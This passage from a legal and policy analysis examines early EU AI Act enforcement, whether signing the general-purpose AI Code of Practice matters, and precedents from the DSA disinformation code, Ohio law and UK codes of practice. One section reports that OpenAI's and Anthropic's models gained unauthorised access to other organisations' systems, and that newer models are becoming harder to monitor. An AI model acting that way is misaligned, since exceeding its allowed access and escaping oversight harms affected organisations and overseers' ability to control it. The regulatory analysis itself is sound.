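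Signatories were also supposed to have a lighter administrative burden. Nobody has published figures to show whether they do, such as the hours signatories and non-signatories spend answering the AI Office. The first formal letters are the closest available evidence.

### The letters of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. On 26 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the letters in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

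More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with European copyright rules. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form summarising their training data, or that had not answered informal requests about copyright. Officials can establish either failure in a few minutes by checking a website or an inbox, and both have little to do with signing the Code. The Act requires developers to publish the summary, and the Commission's form for it is separate from the Code, so a signatory that had not published one was as open to questioning as Meta or DeepSeek would have been.

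Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security. Virkkunen asked how they protect their models, physically and electronically, against theft by people or by AI. She also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after public release. She told Euractiv that only some providers received these questions because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with others over the previous months.

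The Commission did not name the companies that received its information requests. Euractiv asked Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI whether they had received one, and none replied immediately. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report in The Star, describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A company that ignores the first request gets a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

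Some recipients of the AI Office's letters, probably a good number, had not signed the Code. The September list contains 22 companies, including xAI, so even if the Office wrote to all of them, at least nine of the "more than 30" recipients would have been outside the Code. A few of the firms that left the list may have left after 24 August, but the April and September lists together name only 30 companies, which is still fewer than the number of recipients.

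This doesn't show that the AI Office singled out non-signatories. If 12 of the 22 signatories (55%) and 20 non-signatories received a letter, the comparison would depend on how many non-signatories there were in Europe. If there were only 25, 80% of them would have been questioned, and refusing to sign would look like a disadvantage. If there were 60, only 33% would have been, and signing would look slightly worse than refusing. Nobody outside the Commission knows the real split or the number of non-signatories.

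### Further questions for two signatories

In the summer of 2026, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Commission officials said, in remarks carried by Euronext's news service, that both companies had told them privately before going public. One official added that the Commission might follow up more formally.

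The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI, which had signed every chapter of the Code.

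In October, the Commission sent the two companies formal questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office had found insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss the subject.

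These questions went well beyond whether the two companies had the documents that the Code requires. The Commission had promised to concentrate on signatories' adherence to the Code, and it may think the questions do that, since the Safety and Security chapter covers risk assessment and security. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic received formal demands even though they had signed the Code, told the Commission about the incidents early and supplied documents voluntarily.

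### Signature, cooperation or incident?

Three things might explain which companies the Commission questions: whether a company signed the code, how well it had cooperated before, and whether something had gone wrong. Public information about four large developers, up to early December 2026, helps a little to distinguish these explanations.

| Developer | Signed the Code? | Contact with the Commission before the August letters | Incident reported in 2026? | Follow-up questions reported in autumn? |
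|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All chapters | Offered access to a model in May; gave early notice of its incident | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | All chapters | Several meetings by May, without talks on model access; gave early notice of its incident | Yes | Yes |
| Google | All chapters | Joined the Signatory Taskforce | Yes | No |
| Meta | None | Little known | Yes | No |

Whether a company signed the code does little to explain which companies the Commission questioned in the autumn. Both companies known to have received questions are full signatories, while Meta, which refused to sign and which Borak lists among the companies with incidents, is not known to have received any. This does not show that refusing protected Meta, because the Commission may have questioned it without anybody telling a journalist, or may have thought its incident less serious.

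Prior cooperation looks like a better explanation of the August letters, since Virkkunen gave it as the reason for leaving some companies out. But her remark explains only the security questions, and she did not say which companies she meant. Signing and cooperating also tend to go together. A signatory that attends the Taskforce meets AI Office staff every couple of months, and those meetings may well be part of what Virkkunen called close dialogue. If so, signing indirectly spared some companies a letter in August by giving them regular occasions to talk. A non-signatory could have achieved the same, but it would have had to ask for meetings itself.

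OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated with the Commission to different degrees. In May 2026, OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to a model, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission without discussing access (Landauro, 2026, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*). The professional association IAPP reported growing pressure on Anthropic to open its Mythos model to EU institutions, and said Regnier had warned that the Commission would obtain access if needed once its powers began. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's greater cooperation in the spring does not seem to have earned it better treatment in the autumn. Both companies received formal questions about their incidents, and both face the prospect of an investigation.

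The incidents explain the autumn questions best. They explain the timing, the subject matter and why a signature made no visible difference. They don't fully explain Google's case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September, but no follow-up questions to Google have become public. The Commission may have been waiting for Google's own account, or it may have expected the first two cases to settle the principle. With only four companies and an incomplete record, there is no way to tell.

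In routine supervision, a company can probably avoid formal letters by publishing what the Act requires and answering informal questions. Signing may also help because it brings regular contact. After a serious incident, neither a signature nor a good relationship seems to prevent formal questions. Norwick's refusal to sign would therefore matter most during routine supervision, when officials are deciding whose methods they already understand.

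Officials will also have ways to notice a provider that don't depend on its relationship with them. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. A report from one aggrieved Norwick engineer with good evidence could attract more attention than the company's missing signature.

### Few staff, and no fine so far

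By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine and no formal proceedings against any provider under these rules. Bloomberg has reported that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

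Four months without a fine is not evidence that the Commission is being lenient towards anyone. The regulation that governs evaluations and fining proceedings entered into force only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation also gives companies access to the file, which takes time.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents in the first cases. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it applies to what happened during internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission uses the Code to decide what a proper risk assessment would have included, it will be applying promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made. Norwick, a non-signatory, made no such promises, but officials would probably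 rely on the decision when they assessed Norwick.

The team doing this work is small. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. The difference is too small to matter and may come from different dates or ways of counting. Around 40 people must read the security answers, follow up the incidents, prepare possible investigations and evaluate models that change every few months.

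A unit of that size has to choose what to examine, and its choices so far seem to reflect a heavy workload more than a wish to punish. Officials can spot a missing form quickly and cannot ignore a publicised incident, but carefully studying an unusual and apparently harmless testing method, such as Norwick's simulation, takes time and can wait. That may suit Norwick for a while, but its explanation could go unread until something goes wrong, when officials would read it with the incident in mind.

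The AI Office may not read signatories' documents any more closely. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, for example. Without that capacity, the AI Office can check whether a signatory has filed a Safety and Security Framework much more easily than whether the company's engineers follow it.

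## What happened to platforms that refused the EU disinformation code?

No one has been fined under the AI Act yet, so the GPAI Code provides little evidence of what happens in a contested case when a company refuses to sign. The EU's code on disinformation has a longer record. It began as self-regulation and later became a benchmark under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission has enforced the DSA against both a platform that left the code and platforms that stayed. Christoph calls this the closest precedent for how the AI Office might use its powers.

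Twitter, now X, was the platform that left the code. In December 2025, the Commission fined it €120 million for breaking the DSA's rules on transparency and deceptive design. Some of those rules overlap with the code, but leaving the code was not one of the breaches.

### From self-regulation to a benchmark

Online platforms and advertisers agreed the first code in 2018. The Commission published guidance on its shortcomings in 2021, and 34 signatories, including Twitter, adopted a much stronger version on 16 June 2022. *The Code*, the official page of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, lists 43 commitments and 128 specific measures, covering areas such as advertising revenue, fake accounts, fact-checking and data for researchers. Signatories choose which measures to accept, but must explain why any they leave out are irrelevant to their services.

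Twitter, now X, left the disinformation code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought it. The code lets any signatory withdraw by notifying its task-force. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, announced the departure with the warning "You can run but you can't hide", referring to the DSA, which began to apply to the platform that August. X did, however, sign the EU's revised code on illegal hate speech in January 2025.

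The remaining signatories asked the Commission in October 2024 to assess their code under Article 45 of the DSA, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, endorsed it in February 2025, effective 1 July. Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* described X as the notable exception among the major platforms. Snapchat and Pinterest are also missing from the list of signatories.

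Under Article 45 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission and the Board are to encourage voluntary codes and assess whether they have clear objectives and measurable indicators, but no platform has to join one. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. Article 35 lists cooperation through a code as one example of such a measure.

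Recognition also brought audits of code commitments for signatories of this size. Under Article 37, an independent auditor must check every year whether the platform has kept those commitments and its duties under the DSA. If the result is not positive, the platform has a month to report how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. X still needs an annual audit of its statutory duties, but it has no commitments under the disinformation code to audit.

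The Commission has described the code's role as a benchmark in two ways. *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (European Commission, 2025) calls it a benchmark for "determining platforms' compliance with the DSA", which seems to cover all platforms. *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (European Commission, 2026) calls it a benchmark for large platforms that "adhere to and comply with its Commitments". Under the narrower wording, officials would use the code to judge Google and Meta but not X. The signatories also agreed in the preamble that nobody should treat the code as interpreting the law. X could quote that against an official who used the code to decide what Article 35 requires, although an agreement among companies does not bind the Commission.

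### What recital 104 can and cannot do

The DSA's only express statement about refusing a code is in recital 104. If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", the refusal "could be taken into account, where relevant" in deciding whether the platform has broken the law. This permits an adverse inference only if the Commission invited the platform, the platform failed to explain its refusal properly, and the refusal is relevant to a duty in the DSA. Under the same recital, taking part in a code does not in itself create a presumption of compliance.

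Recitals come before the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for them. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a recital cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The Commission may therefore cite recital 104 when arguing whether a platform's measures were "reasonable". It cannot use the recital to create a duty to sign, to fine a platform for refusing, or to make the platform prove its innocence.

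Some commentators give the recital more force than this. Democracy Reporting International, itself a signatory of the code, argues in its 2025 analysis *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* that platforms outside the code must show that their own measures are equally or more effective. The think tank interface is more cautious, arguing that refusal does not necessarily mean non-compliance, but that a large platform that refuses must explain clearly how else it will meet its duties. Interface's reading is closer to the law, because Article 35 requires effective and proportionate measures, and a measure can be both without matching the best one in a voluntary code.

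X's main tool against false posts is Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate one another's. If X could show that notes appear on most false election posts within hours and that far fewer people share the posts afterwards, its refusal of the code would add almost nothing to the Commission's case, because the Commission would have direct evidence of how well the notes work. If X had never measured their effect and gave no reason for rejecting the code's alternatives, the Commission could more reasonably infer that X had not taken the risk seriously. Even then, the missing measurements would be much stronger evidence of this than the refusal.

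Recital 104 is also a poor fit for X's departure. Twitter left the code in 2023, two years before the code gained any status under the DSA, and leaving a self-regulatory scheme is not obviously the same as refusing an invitation to join a recognised code. The Commission could rely on the recital with confidence only if it invited X again and X refused without a proper explanation.

### The commitments that signatories dropped

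On 22 January 2025, a few weeks before the endorsement, the Commission published new lists of the measures that each large platform accepted. Signatories had revised their lists, as the code's preamble expressly allowed them to do before the conversion. Democracy Reporting International compared the new lists with those of 2022 for eleven services. The table shows the totals of its counts for each company.

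| Company | Services counted | Measures accepted, 2022 | Measures accepted, 2025 | Change | Fact-checking chapter in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, Bing, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% | Left entirely |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | Kept in part, if similar services do the same |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% | Left entirely |
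| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% | Kept nearly all on Facebook and Instagram, subject to review |

Fact-checking lost the most support. The average service accepted 6.6 of the 12 fact-checking measures in 2022 but only 2.4 in 2025. The number of measures accepted fell by 55% for political advertising and by 52% for support for researchers. Every platform abandoned the commitment to develop and fund an independent body to vet researchers seeking access to data.

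The companies' reasons varied widely in quality. Google, Microsoft and TikTok pointed out that they ban political advertising, which makes the measures on it less relevant. Democracy Reporting International fairly replies that someone still has to check whether the bans work. LinkedIn called the fact-checking measures disproportionate to its risk profile, but in its risk assessment for 2024 it had rated election misinformation a high risk and named external fact-checkers among its safeguards.

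The prospect of audits probably encouraged some of these cuts. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design. But the cuts also came the same month that a new American administration took office and Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme. The platforms may have been responding to politics as much as to law, and the counts don't distinguish between the two motives.

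Together, the four companies withdrew 264 acceptances of individual measures. Democracy Reporting International counts 132 measures that a service can accept under the code, so Twitter's departure removed at most 132 acceptances, half as many as the four companies withdrew while remaining signatories. The comparison is crude, because some measures matter far more than others and some of those dropped no longer applied, but it shows that a list of signatories can be a poor guide to how much of a code is in force.

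Partial withdrawal also weakens the code as evidence against X. A code is persuasive as a benchmark partly because it records what responsible firms do. If the Commission argued that a responsible platform works with independent fact-checkers, X could answer that YouTube has signed the code and accepts none of its fact-checking measures. The Commission might reply that YouTube must then show that its alternatives work, but it would ask the same of X.

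Google loses some of the benefit of membership by dropping measures from its list. The Commission treats only "full adherence" as a possible way of reducing risk under the DSA, and the preamble refers to signing up to all the measures relevant to a service. A company that has left a whole chapter must therefore argue that the chapter was irrelevant or defend its substitutes. Google does avoid an audit of the measures it dropped. Recital 104 may not apply to it either, since it still takes part in the code and has given an explanation, however thin.

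X's complete refusal matters more for public information. Large signatories report every six months, and most kept their reporting commitments in 2025. According to Democracy Reporting International, these reports have been the only source of figures on how many researchers applied to each platform for public data and how many it rejected. X's figures became public because the Commission investigated the company.

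### The Commission's case against X

The Commission first wrote to X about systemic risks on 5 September 2023, because X had missed the legal deadline of 28 August for its first risk assessment, which arrived on 14 September. In October the Commission sent a formal request for information. On 18 December 2023 it opened proceedings under Articles 34 and 35 on systemic risk, Article 16 on handling reports of illegal content, Article 25 on deceptive design, Article 39 on advertising records, and Article 40(12) on data for researchers. When it announced the case, it said it would examine how well Community Notes and related policies countered information manipulation, which is the subject of the code X had left seven months earlier.

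The fine did not concern Community Notes or X's other policies against information manipulation. In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), it found breaches of Articles 25, 39 and 40(12) only, and none of these requires a platform to join a code or employ fact-checkers. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, sets out the evidence for each:

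- X sold its blue "verified" badge to anonymous subscribers. Staff who reviewed applications spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account, too little to check anyone's identity.
- Its advertising archive made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one. In a French sample, the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements that users had seen.
- It approved no researcher's application for data before 26 January 2024, and by May of that year it had rejected 95.8% of them.

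The Commission could have found the same breaches by a signatory. It calculated the fine from the nature, gravity and duration of the breaches, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The code does not appear in the decision's headings, including those on the breaches and on aggravating and mitigating circumstances. Even if the reasoning refers to the code in passing, refusal to sign was not a ground for finding a breach. The code includes commitments on advertising libraries and researcher access, so X might have avoided two of the breaches by carrying out those commitments well, but it could have done the same work without signing.

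The Commission did hold X to one industry practice that nobody had signed. Other platforms used similar badges to mark accounts whose owners they had identified, as Twitter once had. The Commission objected that X had changed the checks behind the badge but kept its familiar look, so users trusted accounts nobody had verified. X complained that the Commission was imposing a specific approach to verification. But the common practice mattered because it had shaped what users believed. Refusing to sign a code has no such direct effect on users, so the Commission would need other evidence to link the refusal to any harm.

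X also objected to the Commission using X's risk assessment reports as evidence, arguing that this would create bad incentives. Norwick, the imaginary AI developer, has the same worry about its gap analysis. X lost on all three grounds, so Norwick should assume that officials will use whatever it files.

The decision required X to correct the breaches. X's plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access went to the Board, which considered it insufficient overall. The Commission nevertheless approved the plan in July 2026, after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out before an independent audit (the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). Article 75 of the DSA allows such a plan to include a promise to join a relevant code, but the Commission mentioned no such promise when it announced what X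 would do. The plan was an obvious opportunity to bring X back into the disinformation code, if the Commission had wanted to use the case for that.

### How signatories fared under the same law

TikTok, which signed the code, is the closest comparison because the Commission investigated its advertising archive under the same article. The Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok on 15 May 2025. On 5 December, it fined X, a non-signatory, €120 million. The same day, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok to improve the archive and imposed no fine, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur (2025) reported.

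The two companies' conduct explains their different outcomes better than whether they signed the code. TikTok offered commitments that, according to the Romanian regulator ANCOM, addressed all the concerns in the investigation. X disputed every ground, as well as the completeness of the Commission's file and the procedure for seeing it. Article 71 of the DSA lets any platform under investigation offer commitments, whether or not it has signed a code. X's case also covered two further breaches. Membership may have helped TikTok indirectly, since signatories meet the Commission regularly in the code's task-force and may find it easier to negotiate, but no public evidence shows that it did.

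Signing the code has not protected TikTok or Meta from later cases. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommendations draw users into harmful "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). On 3 December it announced a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

The Meta case is more revealing, because it applies the duties on systemic risk for which the code is supposed to be a benchmark. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticised Meta for failing to study tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as faked endorsements by public figures, and for learning little over four annual risk assessments. It suggested six kinds of remedy, including checks on advertisers' identities and better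 tools for reporting scams, none of which refers to the code. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, Meta faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum that applies to non-signatories.

The Commission has also pressed signatories on disinformation itself. In August 2026, the EU told Meta and TikTok to increase monitoring and fact-checking after a false rumour of an open border contributed to a deadly rush into the Spanish territory of Ceuta (AFP, *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). Both companies had kept some fact-checking commitments in 2025, with conditions.

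### The disinformation case that is still undecided

The December 2025 decision covered three of the four case files the Commission had opened on X. The fourth, DSA.100100, includes the duties on systemic risk, and the Commission has not announced a finding on whether Community Notes adequately addresses disinformation. X's refusal of the code could matter in that case, although it could not in a dispute about advertising records. The Commission would have to decide whether to judge Community Notes by its results, compare it with the code's measures, or count X's absence from the code against the company under recital 104.

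If the Commission chose the last course, X could reply that it left before the code had legal status, that the recital is not a rule, and that several signatories have also rejected the fact-checking chapter. A decision based mainly on X's refusal would therefore be vulnerable in court. It would be much harder to overturn if it were based on evidence about the notes, with the refusal as a supporting detail, but then it would be unclear how much the refusal had counted.

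The Commission's separate investigation of Grok, the chatbot built into X, may produce a ruling on systemic risk sooner. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that X users generated and spread at least 23,000 sexualised images of children with Grok, and that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned the chatbot. A finding against X would clarify what a risk assessment must include, but would probably add little about the consequences of refusing a disinformation code, because the sexual abuse of children is illegal whatever codes a platform has signed.

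X has also challenged the €120 million fine in court, and in September 2026 the United States announced that it would join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The judges will review the three transparency breaches, so they have little reason to rule on recital 104. Even if they ruled on it in X's favour, Norwick could not rely too heavily on the ruling, because the DSA mentions refusal only in a recital, whereas the AI Act's binding articles require non-signatories to demonstrate alternative adequate means.

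## How do other laws treat firms that depart from a code?

The AI Act requires Norwick to show alternative adequate means of compliance, but it does not specify who wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Some other legislatures have settled the point. Ohio's statute provides that it will not count against businesses that do not follow a recognised security framework. In Britain, an employer that departs from an approved safety code may have to prove that it obeyed the law. Parliament also once voted to make some newspapers pay their opponents' legal costs even when the newspapers won.

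### Ohio's defence for firms that follow a framework

In 2018, Ohio enacted a defence for businesses against any tort claim (a civil claim for a wrong such as negligence) that poor security caused a data breach. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business qualifies if it keeps to a written security programme that "reasonably conforms to an industry recognized cybersecurity framework". The statute's list of frameworks includes one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards.

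Ohio's 2018 statute provides an affirmative defence, so a business that relies on it has to prove that it qualifies. Suppose hackers steal customer records from two Ohio shops, one with a security programme based on the NIST framework and the other with a programme of its own design. The first shop can try to defeat the lawsuit by proving that its programme qualifies. The second has no such defence, but its customers must still prove that its security was unreasonable, as they did before 2018.

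The law firm ZwillGen expected businesses to have trouble showing that they conformed to some of the security laws on Ohio's list, because those laws are flexible. The federal security rule for health data, for example, contains requirements that are "addressable" but not necessarily required. When a framework on the list changes, a business must also conform to the new version within a year. But it may scale its security programme to its size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

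Ohio's legislators foresaw that lawyers might use the list against businesses that didn't follow it. In a closing section of the bill, *Ohio 2017 SB220 Enrolled* (Ohio General Assembly, 2017), they wrote that the Act does not "create a minimum cybersecurity standard that must be achieved" and should not be read as imposing liability on businesses whose practices fall outside it. The codified chapter omits this passage, so a lawyer who consults only the Revised Code could miss it.

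The disclaimer prevents a customer from arguing that the second shop broke the 2018 Act. It probably does not prevent the customer from calling an expert to testify that competent shops follow the NIST framework, because that argument relies on industry practice rather than the statute.

### Written reasons under the UK Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 protects firms that follow a code more strongly than Ohio does, and requires firms that don't to keep records. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issues codes recommending measures against illegal content and other harms, and platforms do not sign them. Under section 49, a platform "is to be treated as complying with a relevant duty" if it uses the measures that a code recommends for that duty.

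A platform that adopts every applicable measure in Ofcom's code complies with the duty even if some illegal content still gets through. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* calls this a safe harbour. If Ofcom came to think the measures were too weak, it would have to change the code.

A platform may use measures other than those in the code, but must then have "particular regard" to users' freedom of expression and privacy. When Ofcom assesses these measures, it must consider whether they cover all the relevant areas of the service and, where appropriate, include safeguards for those rights.

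Suppose a code recommends that a photo-sharing site automatically compare uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a small site instead has a moderator look at every picture before it appears. Section 23 requires the site to keep a written record of the recommended measure it has not taken, the measure it uses instead, how that measure complies with the duty, and how the site has considered freedom of expression and privacy. The site would need to think about privacy in particular, because the moderator sees pictures that users may have meant only for a few friends.

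The record resembles the gap analysis that the European Commission suggests to Norwick, but Parliament made the record compulsory. A site that keeps no record breaches section 23, even if its moderators are excellent. Sites do not have to send the record to Ofcom unless asked. The largest platforms must automatically supply records of their risk assessments, but section 23 does not extend this duty to records of alternative measures. The Commission, by contrast, expects Norwick to report without being asked.

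In its *Record keeping and review guidance*, Ofcom asks how the alternative "fulfils the relevant duty". The moderators therefore do not have to recognise known images as well as the software does. They might miss some of those but catch new ones that are not in any database.

Under section 50, a platform is not liable merely because it departs from a code, although Ofcom and the courts must take the relevant parts of the code into account. Parliament required platforms to explain their departures but did not change the burden of proof, so none of these sections requires Ofcom or a court to find against the photo site if they cannot tell whether its moderators are good enough.

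### When an employer must prove that it complied

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does shift the burden of proof. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, approves codes of practice under the Act with a minister's consent. As with Ofcom's codes, firms do not sign them. Under section 17, a failure to observe an approved code "shall not of itself render" anyone liable to civil or criminal proceedings. But in a criminal trial, if the prosecution proves such a failure, the matter to which the code is relevant "shall be taken as proved unless the court is satisfied" that the defendant complied in another way.

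At a hypothetical packaging firm, Tarrow, workers feed cartons by hand every few seconds into a machine that folds them with a metal arm. Regulation 11 of the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, which HSE's *Safe use of work equipment* (2014) reproduces, requires employers to keep people away from dangerous parts of machinery, or to stop those parts before anyone enters the danger zone. An employer must use fixed guards as far as practicable, then other guards or protection devices, and then aids such as push-sticks.

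Suppose that a fixed guard would make it impossible to feed the machine, and that an approved code recommends a gate that cuts the power when somebody opens it. Tarrow has installed a light curtain instead, a row of beams that stops the arm when a hand interrupts them. HSE prosecutes. The trial would go roughly like this:

1. The prosecution alleges a breach of regulation 11 and shows that the approved code was in force at the time. It cannot charge Tarrow with breaking the code, because that is not an offence.
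2. The court decides whether the recommendation about the gate is relevant to regulation 11. If it is, the prosecution may use it as evidence.
3. The prosecution proves that the machine had no such gate. A photograph would probably do.
4. The court must now accept that Tarrow failed to protect its workers from the arm, unless Tarrow satisfies it that the light curtain did the job. The prosecution still has to prove everything else, such as that Tarrow was the employer and that the arm was dangerous.
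5. Tarrow presents its evidence. A defendant who bears the burden of proof in an English criminal trial has to show that its version is more likely than not.

Tarrow's engineers testify that the curtain is 45 cm from the danger zone and that the arm stops 0.2 seconds after a hand breaks a beam. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 cm in that time, so the arm stops while the hand is still 13 cm away. The prosecution's expert thinks the brake was worn and the arm took 0.3 seconds to stop. In that case, the hand would have travelled 48 cm and entered the danger zone while the arm was still moving.

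If the court finds the two versions equally likely, it must convict Tarrow. Without section 17, it would have to acquit on the same evidence, because the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the curtain was inadequate. If Tarrow had installed the gate, section 17 would not have applied.

A reversal like this can survive a challenge based on the presumption of innocence. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an employer accused of doing too little must prove that it was not practicable to do more. Tarrow would therefore have to prove its point about the fixed guard whatever the code recommended. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld section 40, partly because an employer is well placed to know the facts about its own work. The AI Office could make the same point about Norwick, which knows far more about its simulation than any official does. But Parliament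 enacted the reversal in section 40 in plain words, and the AI Act has no equivalent wording.

HSE's booklet somewhat overstates the effect of section 17. It warns that a court will treat the breach as proven unless the employer shows compliance in "another equally effective way". The Act requires the court to accept as proven only the matter that the code covers, and the employer has to prove only that it complied, even if its method was less effective than the code's. If the gate would have stopped the arm with 40 cm to spare, Tarrow's 13 cm is worse but may still satisfy regulation 11. HSE's web page on the legal status of codes uses the more accurate phrase "in some other way".

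Section 17 applies only to text that HSE has approved. The booklet prints approved text in bold and guidance in normal type. Its paragraphs on regulation 11 are guidance, so they could not reverse the burden against Tarrow. The prosecution would need a more specific code, such as HSE's *Safe use of woodworking machinery* (2014), which covers some aspects of guarding. That code also mixes approved text with guidance, so a furniture maker has to check the status of each paragraph to know where the burden lies.

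The law treats departures from the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road, more gently. Under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, failing to observe the Code does not in itself expose anyone to criminal proceedings, but any party to a case may rely on the failure as "tending to establish or negative any liability", and the court weighs it with everything else. In *Lac and others v Clayton* (2009), a car hit three men who were standing near their own damaged car on a flyover. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, the driver's side argued that the men were partly to blame because, under the Code, they should have moved somewhere safer. The trial judge found that the Code applied only by analogy and that it was not obvious how the men could have followed it on a flyover. The Court of Appeal let that conclusion stand.

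If Parliament had used the Highway Code rule for factories, the missing gate would have been one piece of evidence against Tarrow, and the unresolved dispute about the brake would have led to an acquittal.

### Newspapers that would not join a recognised regulator

A firm can obey all of these codes without joining anything. The Crime and Courts Act 2013, by contrast, gave newspapers legal reasons to join a regulator. It followed the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, which the government set up after revelations that journalists had hacked people's phones. In 2012, Lord Justice Leveson recommended that newspapers regulate themselves through an independent body and that the law encourage them to join it. A Royal Charter created the Press Recognition Panel to decide which regulators were independent enough.

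Section 34 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 shields members of a recognised regulator from exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, in most cases over news, such as libel and privacy claims. Publishers outside a recognised regulator can face these damages, but only for outrageous conduct that showed deliberate or reckless disregard for the claimant's rights. Under section 35, the court must consider whether the publisher could have joined, why it did not, and whether it had satisfactory internal procedures. These rules took effect in November 2015 and remain in force. They pose little risk to a publisher that has careful editors and a good reason for not joining.

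Section 40 of the same Act, on legal costs, was much harsher. English courts normally order the losing side to pay most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a publisher that was not a member of a recognised regulator would have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it won, provided it could reasonably have joined one. The court could have ordered otherwise only if the regulator's arbitration scheme could not have resolved the dispute, or if a different order was just and equitable. With similar exceptions, a member would not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost.

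Suppose a politician sues a local newspaper over a report on his expenses, and each side spends £100,000 on lawyers. Assume that none of the exceptions applies and that a party awarded its costs recovers all of them. A newspaper inside a recognised regulator would pay nothing if it won and £100,000 if it lost. A newspaper outside one would pay £200,000 whether it won or lost, plus damages if it lost. Even an editor who knew the report was true would have had a strong financial reason not to print it.

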